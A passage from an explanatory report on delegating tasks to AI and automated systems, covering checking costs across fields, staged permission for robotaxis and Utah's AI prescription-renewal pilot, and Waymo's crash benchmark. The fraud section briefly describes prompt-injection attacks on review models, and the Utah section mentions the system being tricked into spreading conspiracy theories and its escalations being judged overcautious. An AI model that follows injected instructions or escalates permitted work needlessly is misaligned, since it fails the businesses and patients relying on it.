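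A mathematician therefore has to read the statement and every new definition behind it. These are usually much shorter than the proof, so *v*/*h* remains small, and the mathematician can delegate the whole proof and still take responsibility for the result. If the proof is in ordinary prose, someone has to follow the argument line by line, and a fluently worded mistake on page 40 can take longer to find than the model took to write it.

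### Programming

Programmers can run thousands of tests in seconds, but the tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. If a model writes both the program and its tests, the same mistake can appear in both. At the invoice firm, for example, the model might read 03/04 as 3 April in the program and in the test when the supplier meant 4 March, and the test would still pass. Developers therefore also review code, and the person who knows what the program is for should write at least some of the tests.

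Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published figures that measure different aspects of how they use AI to write code. Anthropic measured who wrote the code, and reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Google DeepMind measured how often a person was involved, and reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The figures are compatible because a model may write every line of a change while an engineer tells it what to change and corrects its plan. AI also writes most of Google's production code, and Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the model's work. Both companies appear to have delegated much more of the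 writing than of the decisions about what to write.

The division of work is similar outside the laboratories. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change.

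Knowing the subject mattered more than working as a programmer. Users whom Anthropic's software rated as novices at the task reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required firm evidence, such as passing tests, so many of the other sessions may also have gone well. In sessions that produced code, software professionals reached verified success 34% of the time and other users 29%. An accountant who knows the reconciliation rules can apparently direct the agent almost as well as a programmer.

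These results come from the company that sells the product, and it used a model to rate both the users' expertise and their success. The model could have rated people as experts partly because their sessions went smoothly. Still, the pattern fits the delegation questions, since someone who understands the task can specify it, spot an odd case and recognise a wrong result.

Most coding errors are reversible because developers keep earlier versions of the code. But restoring an earlier version does not undo what a faulty program has already done, such as deleting a customer database or sending payments. A firm can therefore let a model write freely in a test copy of its software and still require a person's approval before a change reaches the live payment system.

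### Legal research

In legal research, a quick check can fail because people do not use it. Language models sometimes invent court cases, with names and page numbers. Looking up a case takes a minute, yet lawyers and people representing themselves keep citing invented cases in their filings.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material in legal filings. It had 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count for 2026 was 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and does not consider invented citations a major problem.

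The latest drop is partly due to decisions being added to the database late. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, noted that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October. By late November it had gained 150 more, but it showed only 117 for the whole quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries must belong to earlier quarters. The decline from the first quarter to the third is more believable, though late additions could shrink that too.

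*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In the United States, Vaquill counted 207 entries involving lawyers in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). These counts can't be converted into error rates, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many errors went unnoticed.

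Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. Among the 158 entries with a sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though some sums include the other side's legal fees. Sanctions can also harm the client. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a Massachusetts judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs.

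Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch. Hicks, who writes for a non-profit that runs a free citation lookup, separates them from three harder kinds:

| Error | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A citation lookup |
| The case is real but does not support the point | Reading the case |
| A later court has overturned it | A service that tracks later rulings |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

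The checks become slower and need more skill further down the table. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments. These errors look like ordinary legal writing. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer responded to a complaint about invented quotations by removing the quotation marks. The brief still misdescribed the real cases, and a citation lookup would not have found the error.

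Lawyers still have to check the output of specialised tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article in which some tools that search a legal database before answering invented material at rates of 17% to 33%. Those figures describe older products, but the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it whatever the current rate. Courts have also been more lenient when lawyers responded honestly. According to Vaquill, a federal appeals court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty than $2,500 if one lawyer had been "more forthcoming".

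Lawyers nonetheless use AI routinely. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Lawyers can reasonably delegate searching for relevant cases and writing a first draft. Delegating the decision about whether a case supports the argument saves little time, because a lawyer has to read the case to check the answer.

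### Clinical advice

In medicine, a model's own accuracy can differ greatly from the accuracy of the people who use it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it.

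It doesn't follow that the model should replace them, because someone had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts. Finding those facts is much of the work in a clinic, and a patient who consults a model alone has to guess which symptoms to mention. If the patient leaves out something important, the model's answer can cause harm even if it is a good answer to the question asked.

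People with less training may gain more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which language models improved the students' reasoning. But a student who copies the model's answer does well whenever the model is right, so the result doesn't show whether the students would have noticed bad advice. Many of the consultants with the brand strategy case followed GPT-4 to the wrong conclusion, even though most of them had good judgement.

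A language model's scores on written cases matter less than what happens to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not physicians, to use electronic records with or without a language model's assistance. They enrolled 9,691 patients and had experts judge whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

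| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

Failures were slightly more common with the model, but after adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The plausible range ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the model could have helped considerably, made no difference or done slight harm. The reviewers attributed no serious adverse events to the model. The researchers concluded that the assistance was safe and that any benefit was probably modest.

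This supports letting a model advise a clinician who examines the patient and makes the decision. It is weak evidence for letting a model treat patients alone, because the clinical officers may have caught its mistakes. Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI, but they were reading images, where the evidence was in front of them. Narrower clinical tasks, such as renewing an existing prescription, may be ready for more delegation, and Utah has begun to allow this in stages.

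### Fraud review and content moderation

Fraud teams and social media companies handle more cases than people can read, so some automation is unavoidable. They also face opponents who learn what the software catches and change their behaviour, so an unusual case may have been designed to get through.

Gabani's review, *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), looked for the evidence a company would need before using a language model for these tasks. None of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation reported how long each decision took or what it cost in dollars. None tested calibration, which is whether cases that the model scores as 90% likely to be fraud turn out to be fraud 90% of the time. Without calibration, a company cannot sensibly choose the score above which the software should freeze an account, or the lower score above which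 it should send the account to a person.

One of the most detailed studies tested an agent on 500 credit-card fraud investigations. It measured whether the agent found relevant evidence and reasoned consistently, but not its speed, cost or resistance to attack. Such an agent may be able to prepare a file for an investigator, but the study gives a bank little basis for letting it decide whether to block a customer's card.

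The published evidence on moderation is better. Four of 14 sources covered efficiency or cost. In one live test, a company used a large model to train a smaller, faster one, and users' views of unwanted livestreams fell by 6–8%. But another study found that several models rated the same sentences as more toxic when written in African American English than in standard American English.

Attackers can also put instructions to the model in the material it reviews, a technique called prompt injection. In a large public competition that Gabani cites, these attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5% per attempt. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A fraudster can send many invoices, which is another reason for the invoice firm to pay only the accounts in its supplier file.

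Gabani worked alone and searched harder for evidence on moderation than on fraud, which may explain some of the difference. Companies also have good reason to keep their methods from fraudsters. The lack of public evidence therefore does not prove that banks have none, and a firm buying such a system can ask for the evidence privately. Gabani's minimum list covers response time, cost per decision, what each score triggers, whether the model's explanations rest on real evidence, and how the system behaves under attack. Gabani considers a system without evidence on most of these points to be still a prototype.

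Most designs in the review keep the model in a supporting role, such as scoring cases or gathering evidence. That seems right for now, because some mistakes do harm before anyone can correct them. A moderator can restore a wrongly removed post, but a customer whose bank wrongly freezes their account may miss a rent payment before anyone reads the appeal.

### The five settings compared

| | Mathematics in Lean | Programming | Legal research | Clinical advice | Fraud and moderation |
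|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Kernel, plus a person who reads the statement | Tests and code review | Quick for existence, slow for meaning | A clinician's examination, then the patient's progress | Investigation or appeal |
| Cost of an error | Low before others build on it | Usually reversible until the program acts | Fines, or a lost case | Possibly permanent injury | Losses to fraud, or harm to innocent users |
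| Unusual cases | Harmless to the check | Tests may miss them | Common in disputed law | Common, and easy to overlook | Opponents create them |
| Signal of doubt | Not needed | Failed tests | Poor, since invented cases look real | Not shown by these trials | No calibration evidence in 18 fraud sources |
| Who answers | The mathematician | The developer or employer | The lawyer who signs | The clinician | The bank or platform |
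| Usual delegation | Up to the whole proof | Most of the writing, less of the planning | Searches and drafts | Advice to a clinician | Sorting cases and preparing files |

How much of a task to hand to a language model depends mainly on how well the output can be checked and what happens if the check misses an error, not on how difficult the task is. Models can take over proofs that most mathematicians could not produce, but a clerk should still review a routine decision to freeze an account.

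### Whether the checklist goes out of date

A list of tasks that models cannot do goes out of date quickly. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 got all sixteen answers right on 49.7% of the sets, and its successor did so on 73.7%. A firm that left a task to its clerks because of the older model's errors could be wasting their time a few months later. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends that whenever a new model appears, people retest any finding that agents cannot do something.

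These questions stay relevant as models improve, but some of the answers change. A better model makes fewer errors, handles more unusual cases and may give more useful signals of doubt. It does not change whether a bank can recover a payment, how badly a wrong dose could hurt a patient or whose name is on a court filing. Those answers change when someone redesigns the task or the law changes.

Checking a model's work can become easier or harder. Tools such as Lean make it easier. But as models stop inventing cases, the errors that remain in a legal brief are more likely to be subtle, and a lawyer needs longer to find them. A better model's work can therefore need fewer corrections but a more expert checker.

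Suppose a new release cuts the error rate on the invoice firm's difficult invoices from 30% to 1%. If an uncaught error still costs $300, checking every difficult invoice is no longer worthwhile under the firm's cost formula, and many of them could move inside the model's operating domain. Requests to change a supplier's bank details should stay outside it, because a single successful fraud could cost the firm far more than $300 and fraudsters will keep looking for wording that gets past the model.

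People disagree about how suddenly language models gain abilities. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes evidence from METR that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years, and introduces a study of whether this happens across the economy. If models improve in surges, an annual review could be badly out of date for most of the year. Retesting at each release is safer than retesting on a fixed date.

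Retesting also helps catch releases and settings that perform worse. Gemini 4 Neon was more consistent than Gemini 4 Carbon, the flagship of the same family. When Carbon's reasoning effort was reduced from high to low, which a firm might do to save money, the share of mathematical and rule-following tasks on which it gave sixteen correct answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. The same change barely affected its results on images. The invoice firm should therefore record the model, its settings and the date beside every conclusion about what the model can do. It should also keep examples of the tasks it has rejected and rerun them whenever the model or its settings change.

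## Granting permission in stages

Users or regulators usually give a system that has passed its tests limited permission at first, then expand it as results come in. They can let the system do more of the task, which raises its level of automation, or let it do the same part of the task in more conditions, which widens its operational design domain (ODD). Waymo and Tesla both want to run cars without drivers, but they have taken these steps in opposite orders.

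### Waymo's route and Tesla's

Waymo first removed the driver within a small area and has been enlarging that area since. After testing with trained employees behind the wheel, it opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. It later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities.

The main attraction of this route is that the evidence comes from the same conditions the claim is about. A million driverless miles in Phoenix are direct evidence of how the system drives there. No customer has to stay alert, and the company can restrict the whole fleet when it finds a fault. But growth is slow, because each new city has weather, road layouts and driving habits that the earlier record may not cover. People elsewhere get no benefit while they wait.

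Tesla started with supervised automation almost everywhere its customers drive and planned to remove the need for supervision later. Since late 2022, any customer in North America has been able to buy its Full Self-Driving feature, which handles city streets as well as motorways but requires the driver to watch the road.

This route helps customers sooner and exposes the software to far more driving situations. At the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in late 2025, its cars would meet a hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles about once a year. Tesla's customers, with millions of cars, would meet it much more often, and engineers could use those encounters to improve the software before anyone relies on the software alone.

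Tesla's supervised record doesn't show how safe the car would be without a supervisor, because it measures the driver and the software together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99 in every 100. There would be one uncaught mistake per million miles with a supervisor and 100 without. Tesla can study the moments when drivers took over, but many drivers take over out of caution, so someone has to work out what the car would have done if they hadn't.

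By late 2026 Waymo had the stronger record of driving without anyone at the wheel. But it had also gone through the school-bus and flooded-road recalls and a suspension of freeway service, so operating in a smaller domain had not prevented unexpected problems.

Tesla has a much shorter record of driving without supervisors. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 the company began offering some rides without one. Commercial service with the Cybercab followed in September. Tesla had years of supervised driving across a continent, yet it began removing the supervisor in a single city, much as Waymo had.

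A firm that buys a language model has the same choice. It can let the model finish one narrow task alone, or let it draft everything and ask staff to approve the results. The second option is safer only if the staff catch mistakes, which the testers in Anthropic's experiment seldom did.

### California's permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may operate automated cars on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers in them.

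| Permission | Agency | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Tests with a trained person ready to take over |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Tests with nobody at the wheel, a remote communication link and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| Deployment | DMV | Use by the public, outside a test programme, within the approved ODD |
| Passenger service | Utilities commission | Pilot rides without fares, then paid rides, with separate permits for cars with and without drivers |

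The DMV relies heavily on what the manufacturer certifies. A company applying for deployment must certify, for example, that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the ODD it has disclosed. The commission asks about matters largely unrelated to driving, such as how a passenger alone in the car can get help.

A company that wants to enlarge its territory needs approval from both agencies. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a much wider area for Waymo, covering much of the San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Santa Clarita to San Diego. The utilities commission approved passenger service in the wider territory on 14 August 2026. For the 266 days in between, Waymo could run driverless cars in the new areas but not sell rides there.

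The delay makes would-be passengers wait longer, and it is hard to tell whether it made the service any safer. The DMV's approval came four days after Waymo had put its school-bus fix on every car, and the recall over flooded roads came between the two approvals. The permitted area and the software were changing on separate timetables. A permit for a wider area does not establish that the next software release will drive well there, so the company still has to judge each release itself.

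### What other regulators approve

Regulators elsewhere also give permission for limited uses, but they differ in whether they approve a product, a company or both.

| Regime | What needs approval | Who decides | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation 185 | A type of vehicle with an automated driving system | A national vehicle authority | An audit of the maker's safety management and safety case, plus track and road tests |
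| EU regulation 2022/1426 | A type of fully automated vehicle | A member state's vehicle authority | Documents, an audit and tests of how the system handles its ODD |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | A vehicle's self-driving features, with a company answerable for them | The transport secretary | Whether the vehicle can drive safely and legally without a person watching |
| US medical-device review | A device for a stated use | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Equivalence to a device already on sale, or direct evidence of safety and effectiveness |
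| English legal-services regulation | A law firm | The Solicitors Regulation Authority | Whether the firm and its solicitors can meet professional rules |

The UN regulation is not yet in force. The underlying agreement gives governments six months from the notification in July 2026 to object, so the regulation should take effect in January 2027 for those that do not object. Those countries will then accept each other's approvals of vehicle types, but each will keep its own traffic law. Britain's main scheme has not started yet either.

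Local authorities' powers also vary. In Britain, a driverless service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local taxi-licensing authority, whereas Californian cities can object to a robotaxi permit but not veto it.

The English approach is the least technical. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Named solicitors are accountable for the system's work, and it needs the client's approval before each step. It may not propose case law, which avoids the invented citations that have embarrassed many lawyers.

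This gives clients someone to hold responsible, but the authorisation applies to the firm, not to a particular version of the model. If the firm changes models, its solicitors have to judge whether the new one is good enough. Vehicle and device regulators follow changes to the product more closely. The FDA, for instance, can approve a plan for future changes, so that a maker who stays within the plan does not need a new review for each change.

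### The Utah prescription pilot

Utah has tried approving a specific company to do a specific task in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily set aside particular state rules so that a company can test AI in a regulated job. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that offers medical advice from a chatbot and video visits with physicians. The text is public as the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Under the agreement, Doctronic opened a service in January 2026 that renews existing prescriptions.

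A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of the current medicine. The system checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

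In ODD terms, the agreement is restrictive because the system may renew only the 192 listed drugs, which treat conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system may not start a new prescription or change a dose. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state explained that the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

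That last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The same memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring recent laboratory results before the system renews certain blood thinners. The list is still far safer than an open one, but the state was too confident in arguing that it already excluded the drugs most sensitive to missing information.

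The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches a pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts disagree about how much review the first stage requires. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's note from January, describes review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives 250 patients. The signed agreement supports Stanford's version, with 250 patients in total regardless of which drugs they take.

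The state later changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to the next phase separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves. Under the original rule, 250 patients on blood-pressure tablets could have ended the advance checks for blood thinners. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, phase 1 now covers at least 2,250 prescriptions.

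### What 250 and 1,000 cases can show

By the rule of three, 250 cases without a harmful error would show that the rate of such errors is below about 1.2%. A thousand such cases would lower the limit to 0.3%. For a service that might handle 100,000 renewals a year, these limits still allow up to 1,200 and 300 harmful errors a year, respectively.

If the true rate of harmful errors is 0.5%, the system would have a 29% chance of getting through 250 cases without one, but less than a 1% chance of getting through the next 1,000. Phase 2 is therefore a much better test, but physicians see those renewals only after the pharmacy has received them. About five patients would get a harmful renewal, and physicians who reviewed the cases quickly might reach some of them before they took the medicine.

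Phase 3 would find such errors slowly. If the service handled 1,000 renewals a month at the same error rate, about five would be harmful, and a 10% sample would include one of them about every two months. Complaints and reports from pharmacists would have to reveal most of the rest.

The limits of 1.2% and 0.3% also assume the cases are independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the system misses one patient's kidney disease, it may get all three renewals wrong. The original count of 250 patients was better in this respect than the new count of 250 prescriptions, although the separate groups probably matter more.

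A harder problem is that the reviewing physician can miss the same thing as the software. In the published results, physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. A pharmacy record shows which medicines a patient has collected but may not show a recent blood test or a new diagnosis. If the patient does not mention the diagnosis, the AI and the physician can agree on a harmful renewal.

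### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results that the state published in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages give:

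| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal and the first physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, the first physician wants more information, the second approves | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal and neither physician approves | 22 |
| AI passes the case on and the physician agrees that it should | 193 |
| AI passes the case on and the physician finds this too cautious | 87 |

The 97% agreement rate is biased upward. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. A fair test would also have given a second physician some of the 655 renewals that the first had approved.

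Even so, a request for more information is different from a harmful error. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported after about three months that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no worse than "minor-to-moderate" risk. *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck the state prepared for the medical board, adds that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it also shows the limits of measuring agreement. If physicians often disagree over harmless cases, a few dangerous disagreements barely change the percentage.

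The measured agreement was lower than the figure the state had quoted. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce had cited a match with human doctors in more than 99% of cases. That figure probably comes from the study in Doctronic's proposal, which compared treatment plans in 500 urgent-care visits and found that 99.2% aligned. The study was not good evidence for renewing heart drugs, because urgent care is a different task.

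The agreement lists measures for each phase, including how often the AI agrees with physicians, but gives no pass mark. For its newer pilots, in which AI also starts treatment, the state requires at least 95% agreement before a company can move on. By that standard, Doctronic would fail on the first physician's judgement and pass on the combined one, so anyone choosing between the two measures after seeing the results would also be deciding whether it passed.

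Doctronic could also change the system between phases. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found 31% of the escalations too cautious. That might help patients, but the 250 reviewed cases would then come from an earlier, more cautious version, and the agreement does not restart the count after such a change. The state does not seem eager for one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as saying that in a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome".

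### The call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The members objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live, and that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision. A physician may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or stop a drug that no longer works, and a patient who keeps renewing without such checks can spend years on the wrong treatment.

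The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal, so the service already met the normal standard of care. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and they invited the board to examine the results and future proposals.

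The reply was a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it did not settle the larger disagreement. The board was worried about renewals without a physician, and the safety of phase 1 depends on a physician being involved. The American College of Physicians argued similarly in a letter to the board's chair that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe to use independently.

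Supporters of the pilot also have a serious argument. The state cites estimates that not taking prescribed medicines contributes to about 125,000 American deaths a year, and that 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary-care provider. Ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board's letter implies. A covering physician may approve a queue of requests with little review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own record. The AI should be compared with this routine care as well as with an unhurried appointment.

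But the state conceded in its memorandum that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. After three months, it also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases. Faster renewals may keep a patient from running out of tablets, but they may also remove the appointment at which a physician would have noticed another problem, a risk noted in Stanford Law School's summary.

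Security is also a concern, as Axios reports that researchers tricked the system behind the service into spreading vaccine conspiracy theories. The state responded that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled drugs. The hard stops are more convincing, because the assurance about typical users doesn't cover people who attack the service.

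### Changes since the spring

The criticism changed the pilot. The state began an independent evaluation, which it had not originally planned, and set up a working group with the medical board. It removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines. In May it proposed screening questions about bleeding before each renewal of three blood thinners, and a physician visit after about 90 days. It also recommended that Doctronic ask patients for access to their health records, or offer a free video visit, and record the reason if they declined.

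Doctronic's terms of service had stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The pilot was designed to find out how large the risk was, and without such a change patients would have carried much of it.

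Doctronic was still in phase 1 after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. (The article describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase.) The pilot's first term ended in October 2026. Any continuation would be a new decision, according to the state's FAQ, which lists no extension. The pilot has therefore produced evidence about an AI that prepares renewals for physicians, but not yet about one that renews prescriptions by itself.

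Utah has meanwhile moved on to riskier tasks. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's system writes first prescriptions for acne. The system cannot prescribe tablets and must turn away children, pregnant women and people with severe acne. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a physician reviews the day's prescriptions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. A hundred cases without a harmful error would show only that the rate of such errors is below about 3%. That may be acceptable for skin creams under these restrictions, but it would be far too weak a guarantee for blood thinners.

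The state had about 40 more proposals to consider when it briefed the board. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after adoption without the scrutiny it got at the start. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing system for clinical AI with common standards of readiness. Utah is considering a similar system, a "digital residency" in which the state would monitor an AI system much as a hospital supervises a new doctor.

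Federal law may limit how far Utah can take these pilots, because the state can waive only its own rules. According to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot. But Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review first.

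### Stages for the invoice firm

The invoice firm can set better stages than those in Utah's first agreement, because it can measure errors easily and decide the pass marks before it starts. Shadow running comes first, and the model must stay within the error limits already set for the March release. The model then prepares real payments, and a clerk checks each one before the money leaves. This stage is short because it is mainly meant to find problems that shadow running cannot reveal, such as a payment that the bank rejects and the model submits twice.

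Next, the model pays invoices of up to $1,000 from regular suppliers, and a clerk checks every payment the following day. At a 1% error rate, 1,000 payments would include about ten wrong ones, worth at most $10,000 in total, and most suppliers would return the money. Starting with a $5,000 limit would risk up to $50,000 to learn much the same thing. The firm raises the limit to $5,000 only after this stage, and then checks 20 payments in each batch of 500.

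The firm should move each kind of invoice through the stages separately, so that good results on typed bills from large companies do not lead it to trust the model with sole traders' unusual layouts. It should raise the payment limit and add new kinds of invoice at different times, or it will not know which change caused a rise in errors. If the developer releases a new version during a stage, the firm restarts the count for that stage. The finance manager, not the employee who wrote the model's instructions, decides on each move.

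## Monitoring, withdrawing and renewing permission

A system that has passed every stage still needs monitoring, because its software changes and so do the roads or invoices it deals with. Someone has to compare its record with the agreed standard, narrow the permission if the record gets worse, and decide how much of the old evidence still applies after an update. Waymo, which has a long public record of driving without anyone at the wheel, lost part of its permission in November 2026.

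### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
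| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% fewer |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

The counts in the first three rows can be calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The table includes crashes that other people caused, so Waymo cannot improve its figures by blaming other drivers.

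The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. The difference may arise because a robotaxi can avoid running a red light but can do less about a driver who hits it from behind.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

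Waymo starts with police reports and official estimates of the miles passenger vehicles drive in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so the company weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there.

Local figures matter because human crash rates differ so much between cities. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reprints Waymo's finding that drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Waymo's cars have slightly more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56). Yet they have 90% fewer than human drivers in San Francisco and only 71% fewer in Phoenix, because the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times as high.

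NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human count, treating every 100 reported crashes as about 147. Without this adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The right adjustment for each city is uncertain, but the airbag comparison uses no adjustment and still gives an 82% reduction.

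The benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Only one vehicle belongs to Waymo's fleet when a Waymo collides with a human driver. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

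Waymo also gives 95% confidence intervals. Three serious-injury crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, which is 85% to 99% below the expected 58. For all injury crashes, the interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. These intervals account only for chance, so the true reductions could lie outside them if the benchmark is wrong.

### Objections and replies

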